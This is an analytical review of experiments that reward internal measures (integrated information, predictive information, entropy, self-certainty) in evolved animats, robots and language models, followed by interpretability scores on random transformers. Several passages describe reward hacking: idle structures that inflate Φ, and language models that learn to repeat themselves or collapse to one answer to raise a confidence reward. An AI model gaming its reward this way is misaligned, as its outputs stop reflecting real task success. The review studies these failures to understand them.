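An internal measure has less influence when it is added to the task score than when it is the whole score. Schossau and colleagues tried both, evolving Markov brains for a task alone, for the task combined with each of eight measures, and for each measure alone. The brains and tasks were the same throughout, so the comparison is cleaner than one between Edlund's animats and Yaeger's agents.

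### Catching blocks and producing random-looking bits

One task is a version of block-catching from *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012). The animat moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. It is six units wide, with two sensors on each side of a two-unit gap. It must catch blocks that are two units wide and avoid those that are four units wide. The 80 trials cover every combination of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions. As in the harder versions of the task, the animat needs memory to tell the blocks apart, because most sensor readings fit either size.

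An animat that ignores its sensors gets 36 trials right however it moves, because it happens to catch 14 of the 40 small blocks and miss 22 of the 40 large ones. An animat that avoids every block gets 40 trials right. Perfect play is rare. In the experiments of Marstaller and colleagues, only 18 of 200 populations of Markov brains reached it within 10,000 generations. Populations that fall short usually get stuck at about 80% of the maximum.

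The other task involves no body or environment. The brain receives one bit that alternates between on and off, and must produce a sequence of bits that looks random. After 500 steps, the researchers compress the sequence with the Lempel–Ziv–Welch algorithm, which replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones. The score is the number of symbols in the compressed version. The brain's gates are deterministic, so it has no source of randomness. A brain that copied the alternating input would score about 44 in a standard version of the algorithm. The evolved brains averaged somewhere between 95 and 120.

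Schossau and colleagues ran 128 separate evolutions of 10,000 generations for each combination of task and measure.

### What the bonus is worth

When a measure is combined with a task, fitness is 1.1^α × (κ / κₘₐₓ + 1), where α is the number of correct trials (or symbols), κ is the measure and κₘₐₓ is its maximum. The second factor can at most double fitness, which has the same effect as about 7.3 more correct trials. An animat with the maximum value of the measure and 73 correct trials would therefore be slightly fitter than a perfect player with a value of zero, but one with 72 would be less fit.

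The formula multiplies, but taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log₁.₁(fitness) = α + log₁.₁(κ / κₘₐₓ + 1)

The second term is a bonus of 0 to 7.3 trials that is the same for good and bad players. The first half of the measure's range adds 4.3 trials and the second half adds 3.0.

This works only because the task score is an exponent. If the researchers had multiplied the number of correct trials by the same factor, an animat with 40 correct trials and the maximum value of the measure would have tied with a perfect player whose measure was zero. How much task performance the measure can make up for matters more than whether an experimenter multiplies or adds.

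The measure may have counted for even less relative to task success. Schossau and colleagues give the simpler formula, but they took most of their other settings from an earlier study by Marstaller and colleagues, which multiplied an animat's score by 1.1 for each success and also divided it by 1.1 for each failure. Under that rule, turning one failure into a success raises fitness by 21%, and doubling fitness takes only 3.6 more correct trials.

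Even a small bonus can make selection favor useless structure. Suppose a brain has 16 units, so its Φ-atomic can be at most 16 bits. If Φ-atomic starts at zero, adding an idle swapping pair raises it by 2 bits and fitness by 12.5%, whereas catching one more block raises fitness by 10%.

### Which measures helped

The 2015 preprint by Schossau and colleagues reported that five of the measures helped, and that the effects of connection density and sparseness changed sign between the tasks, which did not fit the paper's own conclusions. Schossau's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems*, includes the study with revised results. In this version, the same three measures helped in both tasks, and no measure significantly helped in one task and hurt in the other. The table follows the dissertation.

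| Measure | What it counts | Effect on block-catching | Effect on random-looking bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection density | Share of possible connections that exist | Helped (p < 0.0001) | Helped (p < 0.01) |
| Graph diameter | Steps between the two units that are furthest apart | Helped (p < 0.05) | Helped (p < 0.01) |
| Φ-atomic | Integration, with the network cut into single units | Helped (p < 0.05) | Helped (p < 0.01) |
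| Genome length | Room for genes that specify gates | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| R | Knowledge of the world beyond the current sensor readings | No significant gain | Not applicable |
| Predictive information, sensors to motors | How well sensor readings predict the next movement | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Predictive information, sensors to sensors | How well sensor readings predict the next readings | Hurt (p < 0.01) | No significant gain |
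| Sparseness | The opposite of connection density | Hurt (p < 0.05) | No significant gain |

With eight measures tested, one or two could pass the 5% level by luck. A common correction divides that level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006. For block-catching, only the result for connection density is certain to pass this stricter level. The evidence for graph diameter and Φ-atomic is stronger than their block-catching p-values alone, because both also helped in a very different task.

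Connection density had the strongest effect, and Schossau also found it the most reliable measure for producing perfect block-catchers. Few people would take the number of connections in a brain as a sign of ability, but rewarding it probably helped because Markov brains begin with only a few gates and have to grow before they can solve the task. Rewarding sparseness would have hurt for the same reason. Rewarding a longer genome was not enough, perhaps because a genome can grow without specifying any more gates.

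This makes it harder to attribute Φ-atomic's success to integration. A brain needs connections to have any integration, so a bonus for Φ-atomic is partly a bonus for connections. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a density bonus that adds the same number of connections. Schossau recommends graph diameter and density in practice, since both take much less computation.

Rewarding predictive information favours animats that react directly to what they sense, but catching blocks requires memory. Marstaller and colleagues had already found that, in animats selected only for the task, predictive information from sensors to motors rose at first and then fell as the hidden units took over more of the control. A bonus for predictive information would have rewarded the animats for staying at the earlier stage.

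The conflict is more direct in the random-bits task. A brain that copies the alternating input to its output has 1 bit of predictive information from sensor to motor, the most that a one-bit sensor allows, but its output is about as far from random as possible. Copying could not win even with the bonus, because the bonus is worth only 7.3 symbols and copying loses at least 50.

The sensor-to-sensor version should have made no difference in this task, because the experimenters fix the input and the measure is therefore 1 bit for every brain by definition. Yet Schossau reports that selecting for the sensor-to-motor version raised the sensor-to-sensor value, and has no explanation. The values for this task may therefore not quite match the definition.

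### Keeping mutations until they become useful

Schossau and colleagues credit the successful bonuses with preserving neutral mutations, which do not yet affect performance. For example, a mutation might make a hidden unit store which side of the animat a block was on a moment ago. No gate reads this unit yet, so the animat catches no more blocks than before. A later mutation could connect the unit to a motor and improve the animat's performance, but only if the first mutation is still in the population.

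A mutation that slightly raises the rewarded measure will usually be lost. In a population of 100, a genome of average fitness has a 37% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, and a neutral mutation that appears in one brain has only a 1% chance of ever spreading to the whole population. If the mutation raises the rewarded measure from zero to 5% of its maximum, fitness rises by 5%, and the chance of spreading is nearly 10%, according to a standard formula from population genetics. An increase of 1% of the maximum would give a chance of about 2%.

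The bonus therefore gives structures more time to become useful, but it equally preserves those that never will, such as idle swapping pairs. Whether it speeds up evolution depends on how many of the preserved mutations turn out to be useful, and on how much room the others take up in a brain with ten hidden units.

Rewarding a brain measure along with the task can also help a population move off a local peak, where every small change makes performance worse. A mutation that loses two blocks can still spread if it raises the measure enough, but no value of the measure can make up for losing eight.

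In *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Kirkpatrick (2021) tested this kind of bonus more thoroughly, using R. Over 800 evolutions of block-catchers, those with the bonus reached clearly higher performance than those without it. Schossau's experiment had found no significant gain from R, but Kirkpatrick's had six times as many runs and lasted 40,000 generations instead of 10,000, so it could detect smaller or later effects.

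Kirkpatrick tested the animats with other block sizes and a wider gap between their sensors, to check whether the bonus had made them fit their training conditions too closely. Wherever the difference was significant, the animats evolved with the bonus did better. The bonus also made it possible to evolve animats using far fewer trials for each one, with little loss in performance. This fits its role as a tie-breaker, since animats tested on only a few blocks often have the same score.

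To find out why the bonus works, Kirkpatrick compared brains evolved with and without it. In both kinds, about 8% of the connections were simple feedback loops. Their histories differed more, because mutations in the two sets of lineages had changed R and performance in different combinations. Kirkpatrick concludes that the bonus changes the course of evolution but not the kind of network that results. This conclusion is consistent with the neutral-mutation explanation, though it does not identify a particular mutation that the bonus preserved and the animat later needed.

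R is also a special case, because calculating it requires a description of the world. Marstaller and colleagues reduced the world to four facts: whether any sensor detects the block, which side it is on, how large it is and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that they chose the facts they considered important. A good player needs to know much the same things, so a bonus for R contains a hint about the task, unlike bonuses for Φ-atomic and density.

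Still, more R is not always better. Kirkpatrick used a search method that keeps the best performer found at each level of R, not just the best overall. In block-catching, average performance was highest where R was between 0.8 and 1.0 bits, although the four facts would allow up to 4 bits.

### Selecting for the measures alone

Schossau and colleagues then removed the task from the formula and selected only for the measures. As expected, each measure rose when they selected for it. Performance on the random-bits task hardly changed, though selecting for Φ-atomic had a measurable but very small effect.

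The researchers suggest that a brain needs information flowing through it to have any Φ-atomic. Without reward for the task to shape this flow, the brain's output is more or less random, which happens to be what the task rewards. If so, we can learn little from the effect about Φ-atomic as a guide to ability, because the effect depends on the task rewarding randomness.

The effect may be small because a brain doesn't need a long or varied sequence of states to maximise Φ-atomic. The ring of four units can reach its full 4 bits with a pattern that repeats every four steps. An output unit that copied any one of the ring's units would then produce 0011 repeatedly, which compresses very well.

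Block-catching is the more interesting case. The researchers ran this part of the study because they thought maximising R might automatically improve performance if an animat had to move in useful ways to learn about its world. This remains unsettled because they describe the effect on performance in writing only for the random-bits task. For block-catching, they give a plot without averages or significance tests.

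Rewarding a measure without the task is not guaranteed to improve performance on the task. An animat that tracked every block perfectly but caught all the large ones and avoided all the small ones would get none of the 80 trials right, yet it could have as much R as a perfect player. Schossau notes only that Φ-atomic and R had at least some positive effect on each other when each was selected for alone.

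Even among animats selected for the task, the link between R and performance depended on the type of brain. Marstaller and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 in Markov brains, but no significant correlation in artificial neural networks (−0.10). The result in Markov brains therefore gave no reason to expect that selecting for R would work in neural networks.

### Adding predictive information to a robot's reward

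Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, had already tried something similar with learning instead of evolution. Zahedi and Ay had worked on the wheeled robots that learned to travel by maximising predictive information alone, so they had reason to expect that it would help robots learn a task. Their new controllers learned by trial and error. At each update, the algorithm tried pairs of slightly altered controllers and moved towards the ones with the higher reward. The reward was a sum:

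total reward = task reward + β × predictive information

The researchers scaled predictive information to a maximum of 1 and set β as a percentage of the highest possible task reward. They also ran each experiment with plain entropy, which rewards variety whether or not it is predictable, in place of predictive information.

In the first experiment, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. The controller received no reward unless the pole was within 5 degrees of upright, so it got no guidance until it had almost succeeded. Predictive information conflicts with this task because a balanced pole stays at the same angle, which leaves no variation in the sensor readings to predict. With β at 5%, the whole bonus equaled the reward for one second of perfect balance in a 20-second trial.

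All the bonuses sped up learning during roughly the first 4,000 updates. After that, controllers without a bonus overtook those with a 5% bonus and roughly caught up with those with 2.5% and 3.75% bonuses. Controllers with a 1.25% bonus stayed slightly ahead, but the differences were not significant. Entropy, by contrast, improved both learning speed and final performance at every setting.

The second experiment used a six-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible on flat ground. Its controller suited the task, and every small improvement earned more reward. Neither predictive information nor entropy had any noticeable effect.

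In the third, another six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled trap and received no reward until it was outside. The researchers measured the average number of updates it took for the robot to reliably get 5 metres beyond the walls.

| Height of walls | Updates without a bonus | Updates with a 1% bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No walls | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

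The bonus helped more when the escape was harder. But once the robots had learned to escape, those with a bonus performed no better than those without one, and in some cases worse. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that adding predictive information to the task reward in this way is "not generally recommended".

Their explanation resembles the one for neutral mutations. While the task reward stays at zero, it can't be used to tell one failing controller from another. The bonus keeps the robot trying varied movements until one of them produces a task reward. Later, the bonus still rewards variety that the robot no longer needs. The walking robot never had this problem, because its task reward was informative from the start.

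Predictive information did no better than entropy, a simpler measure, in any of the experiments. Similarly, connection density was at least as useful as a theory-based measure in the evolved brains. Variety seems to have been what helped the robots, and entropy gave them that without requiring them to be predictable.

Zahedi and colleagues suggested either reducing the weight of the bonus over time or combining it with the task reward by multiplication or another nonlinear function. Schossau and colleagues multiplied the two, but a bonus for predictive information between sensor readings still made their block-catchers worse. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, so multiplication might still work elsewhere. But the formula used for the block-catchers amounts to adding a bonus of up to 7.3 trials, about 9% of the 80 trials, so there was little reason for it to behave very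 differently from an added bonus.

Reducing the weight looks more promising, because it would keep the bonus while the task reward gives little guidance and remove it before it holds back a controller that has learned the task.

### Where a bonus becomes a target

If an animat ignores its sensors but has the maximum value of some measure, no other animat can beat it when fitness depends only on that measure. When the measure instead adds a bonus to the task score, the animat's 36 correct trials count as about 43. It then loses to any animat that has learned to get 44 right, so it can be eliminated early.

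The bound on the bonus has to be small compared with the performance differences the experimenter cares about. A bound of seven trials is small compared with the 44 that separate an animat that ignores its sensors from a perfect player, but it is large for an experimenter who needs perfect play, since a high enough measure can make up for several mistakes. Dividing by the maximum also matters, because otherwise a measure that grows with the size of the network could eventually outweigh any number of blocks.

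Among animats that perform equally well, a bonus for the measure still affects selection. Once a whole population plays perfectly, fitness differs only because of the measure. Selection then favours any increase in the measure that doesn't make the animats drop blocks, even if it comes from idle pairs of units. In block-catching, such increases have little effect on performance as long as the brains have spare hidden units.

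Rewarding Φ-atomic directly makes it less informative. In animats selected only for the task, a rise in Φ-atomic may be a sign that a brain has acquired memory it needs. If the experimenter has been rewarding Φ-atomic itself, the same rise may have come from that reward. The reward may have made the animats better at catching blocks, but this has to be checked by counting the blocks they catch.

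## A language model rewarded for a score from integrated information theory

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, gave language models a bonus much like the one Schossau and colleagues gave their block-catchers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers rewarded the models for answering maths questions correctly and added a bonus based on integrated information theory. They hoped to strengthen features that the theory associates with consciousness, though they did not think these features would make a model conscious.

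The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

### From a text to a table of transitions

The theory applies to a system of on/off units with known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Akbari and colleagues construct such a system from the text that the model writes:

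1. For each token, they take the model's internal representation, which is a long list of numbers, and adjust it to take account of the question.
2. They reduce each list to between three and six numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most.
3. Numbers above the mean become 1 and the rest become 0. With four dimensions, each token is now in one of 16 states, such as 0110.
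4. They count how often each state follows each other state and convert the counts into probabilities. If 0110 occurs ten times and 1010 comes next in seven of them, the table entry is 0.7.

They treat the dimensions as the units of a network in which every unit connects to every other. They use the table to calculate a score for each token's state, add up the scores, and convert the total to a reward between 0 and 1.

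The first score tried was Φ, which measures how much is lost when a system is cut at its weakest point. Φ takes so much computation that it could be used with at most three dimensions, or eight states. In most of the runs that rewarded Φ, the model's answers became shorter, but they shortened even more in a run that rewarded only accuracy. Accuracy was about the same in all the runs.

### Intrinsic information

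The second score, intrinsic information, leaves out the cuts and requires much less computation. For the step from the current state to the next one, it is

ii = P(next | current) × log₂ [P(next | current) / P(next)]

The first factor, selectivity, is the probability of the next state given the current one. The second, informativeness, compares this probability with its average over all possible current states, P(next). The calculation uses the next state that gives the highest value, then does the same for the previous state and adds the two results.

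Suppose a text with four dimensions repeatedly cycles through all 16 states in the same order. The current state determines the next one, so selectivity is 1. Each state follows only one of the 16 possible states, so P(next) is 1/16. The forward score is 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the backward score is also 4 bits, and the total is 8 bits.

No table of this size can give a higher score. Selectivity cannot exceed 1, and P(next) cannot be less than a sixteenth of P(next | current), because the current state is one of the 16 in the average. If each state instead led to two others with equal probability, and could be reached from two others, the forward score would fall to 0.5 × log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits. If every state led to all 16 with equal probability, the score would be 0.

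A fixed cycle therefore maximises intrinsic information, even though it doesn't depend on the question. A model could come close by repeating the same 16 tokens, if their representations also stayed the same on each round. Such a text would earn no reward for accuracy, but the bonus can be as much as 1, which is also the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer with the maximum bonus would then tie with a correct answer that had none. By comparison, Schossau's bonus was worth at most about seven of 80 blocks.

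GRPO can make the bonus matter even more. Its standard form divides the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. If the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and the division makes a spread of 0.01 count as much as a spread of 0.5. On such questions, training would therefore select for intrinsic information alone.

### Shorter answers, and the accuracy-only baseline

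The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. Akbari and colleagues trained it on maths problems. They pooled the transitions from all its answers to each question into one table. They tested it on similar problems (MATH-500), arithmetic puzzles with a target number (Countdown), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). For comparison, they trained one copy for accuracy alone and another to minimise entropy, which makes a model more certain of each next token.

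| Training | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | Countdown: tokens | Countdown: accuracy | GPQA: tokens | GPQA: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,831 | 89% | 1,189 | 30% | 5,753 | 17% |
| Accuracy only | 2,930 | 90% | 2,283 | 37% | 5,172 | 40% |
| Low entropy | 2,889 | 92% | 3,123 | 43% | 6,142 | 38% |
| Accuracy and ii, 4 dimensions | 2,248 | 89% | 1,078 | 35% | 3,988 | 23% |
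| Accuracy and ii, 5 dimensions | 2,059 | 89% | 1,068 | 30% | 4,846 | 23% |

The paper's headline result is that outputs became up to 31% shorter, with accuracy comparable to the original model's. That figure compares the four-dimensional model with the original on GPQA. A comparison with a model trained for accuracy alone isolates the effect of the bonus. The four-dimensional model's outputs were 23% shorter than that model's, but its accuracy was 23% instead of 40%. The bonus did much better on MATH-500, where the five-dimensional model used 30% fewer tokens than the accuracy-only model and was one percentage point less accurate.

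The GPQA scores are suspiciously low. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. The untrained model scored below that, yet Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reports 52.4% for the same model on the same questions. Perhaps many answers were unfinished or in a format that the marking program could not read. If so, some of the gap between 23% and 40% may reflect how often the models gave a readable answer rather than how much science they got right.

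Another test suggests that the bonus made the models' answers less varied. The researchers had each model answer each question five times and took the most common answer. On Countdown, this raised the untrained model's accuracy from 30% to 58% and the accuracy-only model's from 37% to 57%, but neither model trained with the bonus got above 39%. This method helps only if a model's wrong answers vary, so the two models trained with the bonus probably kept making the same mistakes.

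### Are short texts more predictable, or do they only look it?

Akbari and colleagues think the answers became shorter because the bonus strengthened the causal structure of the text. Text has less room for redundancy when each token depends closely on the ones before and after it. In one of their examples, Cindy has four pets, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. The model trained only for accuracy takes 151 tokens to work out that they have 28 pets in total. The model trained with the bonus takes 42. It gives the same sums but leaves out the sentences that introduce them.

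The paper does not raise the possibility that short texts look predictable merely because they are short. A state that occurs only once in a text has only one successor, so the table gives that transition a probability of 1. Short texts contain more such states.

The preliminary experiments give some support to this idea. They used a smaller model, Qwen-3B-Instruct, on primary-school maths problems, and varied the amount of text used to build the table.

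| Text used for each table | Change in length | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single answer | About −60% | 71%, a fall of 9% |
| All answers to the same question | More than −30% | About 80%, no loss |
| All answers in a training batch | +5% | About 80%, no loss |

These figures imply that the accuracy-only model wrote about 240 tokens per answer and that a 60% reduction left about 95. Some runs used six dimensions, which gives 64 states. If the states followed one another at random, about 23% of the tokens in a 95-token answer would be in a state that occurred nowhere else in it, compared with about 2% in a 240-token answer. The shorter answer would seem more predictable even though both were random.

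The reduction in length was indeed largest where each table contained the least text. But pooling also weakens the connection between an answer and its own bonus, so it might reduce the effect of a good measure too. Another difficulty is that the reward adds up all the token scores, none of which is negative. Sparse counts raise the average score in a short answer, but a long answer has more scores to add. Whether the short or the long answer gets a higher reward depends on how the total is converted to a number between 0 and 1.

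Sparse counting cannot explain the shorter answers in the main experiment, because a 2,000-token answer visits each of 32 states about 60 times on average, even before pooling. Greater certainty alone does not explain them either, because the model trained for low entropy wrote longer answers than the untrained model on all three tests.

The researchers also suggest that their models' lower entropy may indicate stronger causal dependencies. This is weak evidence, since *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning lowers entropy anyway and makes a model's outputs more alike.

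Shuffling the states within each text would remove any real dependence of one state on the previous one, so any intrinsic information left when the score is recalculated would be an artefact of sparse counts. Another useful comparison would be with a model trained for accuracy with a simple penalty on length. If its answers were equally short, equally accurate and just as high in intrinsic information, there would be little reason to credit the theory for these results.

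Neither test would show whether the steps in a shorter answer depend more on one another. To test this, someone could change an early step and let the model continue. For example, if Marcia's six pets became seven, Jan should have 21 and the total should be 32. If the researchers are right, a model trained with the bonus should carry such changes through more reliably than one trained for accuracy alone.

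### The text and the network

Even a real increase in intrinsic information would describe the sequence of states in the text, not the causal structure of the network that wrote it. Integrated information theory defines causal structure by what would happen if someone put the system into each of its possible states, but Akbari and colleagues count only the transitions that occurred. They also use summaries of the token representations as units, instead of parts of the network, and assume how these units are connected.

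Predictable transitions need not be causal. In a line of arithmetic, numbers and operators alternate because of how people write sums, and the table would record this pattern even if no number influenced another. Two networks that produced the same representations for the same text would also get the same score, even if their values of Φ were very different, as they are for a recurrent network and its unfolded copy.

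The researchers acknowledge that supporters of the theory think AI systems lack the causal structure needed for consciousness. Rewarding a model for its score could not give it that structure, because training changes the strengths of a network's connections but not its architecture.

### Rewarding confidence alone

Many more researchers have rewarded language models for confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens. Most of these experiments leave out the reward for correct answers, so they come closer to selecting for an internal measure alone.

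The first results were encouraging. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with low entropy as the only reward. It matched or outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. They concluded that the original model already had abilities it was not fully using. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports gains, and notes that this is odd, because reinforcement learning without an external reward usually encourages exploration by raising entropy.

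In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed several models for longer. One of their rewards was self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from equal. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
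| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The first model's early gain came almost entirely from formatting. The number of answers in the wrong format fell from 67 before training to three after 20 steps. The number of correct answers, regardless of format, barely changed over those steps, from 291 to 289, then fell to 261 by step 40. (The paper's text gives 235, but its detailed counts add up to 261, which also fits the reported accuracy.) The Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions, had little formatting to fix and only got worse. The maths model kept improving, perhaps because its confident answers were more often right.

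A polynomial problem shows both the gain and the loss. Before training, another of the models found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training for low entropy, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it took a shortcut, made a mistake and answered −5x + 3. Words such as "but" and "wait" generally became rarer as training for self-certainty continued. Zhang and colleagues think this helps a model that doubts itself too much but eventually makes it overconfident.

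### Why the gains reverse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards and found the same rise and fall with all of them. One was majority voting, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

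They argue that these rewards mostly amplify whatever the model already prefers. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

The way a reward combines tokens also affects how it fails. One of the five rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and less than 0.0001 for a hundred, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged certainty over tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained for low entropy eventually produced the same character whatever the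 question. The arithmetic of a reward can therefore change the length of answers, which is another reason to compare intrinsic information with a simple length penalty.

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Majority voting makes the model more confident in its separate answer to each problem, but with N problems each one gets only 1/N of the training. Meanwhile, any tendency that affects all the answers, such as a preference for a particular number, gets a push from every problem at once. With few problems, the model settles on separate answers before the shared tendency can take over. With many, the shared tendency wins, and the model gives the same answer to everything.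 In Ding's simplified model, the critical number of problems is roughly

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the initial size of the shared tendency, λ is how strongly it affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In a small network, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, though the theory's predictions of when collapse would occur were poorly calibrated.

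One way to avoid the decline is to stop early. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten steps of training on a single unlabelled example. The researchers had trained the model from scratch on data that excluded the test questions, so it could not have just been recalling the answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) finds that rewarding average self-certainty does not always give lasting gains, and proposes using the signal selectively.

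*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) instead rewards answers to which a second model assigns high probability. The model being trained can no longer raise its reward just by becoming more certain, but the two models may still make the same mistakes.

A reward can also use internal information while remaining tied to the task. In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) reward each stage of a model's reasoning for making the correct answer more likely, and penalize excessive changes to the model. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method improved performance by about 3.7% and doubled token efficiency. One of the models they tested was the DeepSeek model that Akbari and colleagues used. But calculating this reward requires the correct answers, which the confidence rewards were meant to do without.

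## Interpretability scores of networks that have learned nothing

A developer can reward confidence without knowing what a model's activations mean. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers mean, and they score how well their tools do this. Like Φ, most of these scores have no term for how well the network performs. An easy way to check whether ability affects a score is to apply the same tool to a network with random weights, which has no ability.

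### Saliency maps and edge detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained image classifiers with maps from the same classifiers after their weights were randomized. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a picture led the classifier to its answer. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in steps, starting at the output layer and working back, and redrew the map after each step. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM did change.

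The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", no matter which network produced it.

Whether a saliency method fails the test can depend on how the test is set up. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version that combines several objects in one picture, and Guided BackProp passes it. When there is only one object to highlight, maps from a trained and a random network can presumably differ less.

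### Sparse autoencoders and automated scoring

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations at one token, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce h with few active features, so almost every z is 0. They don't specify what the features should represent.

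An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to interpret them:

1. A program collects passages in which a feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "the color black".
3. In a test called fuzzing, the program marks words in a set of passages. In some it marks the words on which the feature was active, and in others it marks different words.
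4. A language model sees the description and judges which passages have the right words marked.

The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

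A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the language model uses the feature for anything.

### Random transformers with readable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied SAEs and automated scoring to the Pythia family of language models, which are transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

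- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

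A separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained for each layer studied, with 32 active features allowed per token, and 100 features from each SAE were scored. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reproduced the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well. At 70 million parameters, randomised models scored lower than trained ones, which fits earlier work on one-layer transformers, where the scores of trained and random models differed.

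One measure, token entropy, did separate them. It is 0 if a feature is active on only one token and higher if its activity is spread over many. The paper graphs its main results but also gives figures for two sample features from each layer studied in the largest model. Each number in the table is an average of these figures over eight features.

| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
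| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| All weights random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In this small sample, the later layers of the random networks scored higher than those of the trained one and had simpler features. One feature in a random network was active only on the "&" sign, a description that is very easy to check, and got a perfect score of 1.000. A feature in the trained network responded to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and got 0.900.

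Token entropy alone would be no better as a score, because the control's features, which respond to noise, have token entropy as high as that of features in the trained network's later layers. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained network had features with both high token entropy and high fuzzing scores.

### What a random network preserves

A network that has learned nothing can still contain a lot of structure, much of it from the text. Any passage involves only a few of the many things that words can refer to. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible ingredients, nearly all of them 0, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

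Wx = (WD)z

Random layers change the directions of the components in their input, but the same few components stay active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may therefore find a direction for "vegetables" in a random network, because the word has a consistent embedding and the random layers keep it distinguishable. The feature's description is correct, but it applies to the text rather than to anything the network has learned.

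Random networks may also add structure. Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and plain noise through a small random network, and the two outputs were almost equally easy to express with a few features. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li and Tong (2026) found that untrained transformers favor certain next tokens by orders of magnitude, because the random weights pull all their representations towards a common direction.

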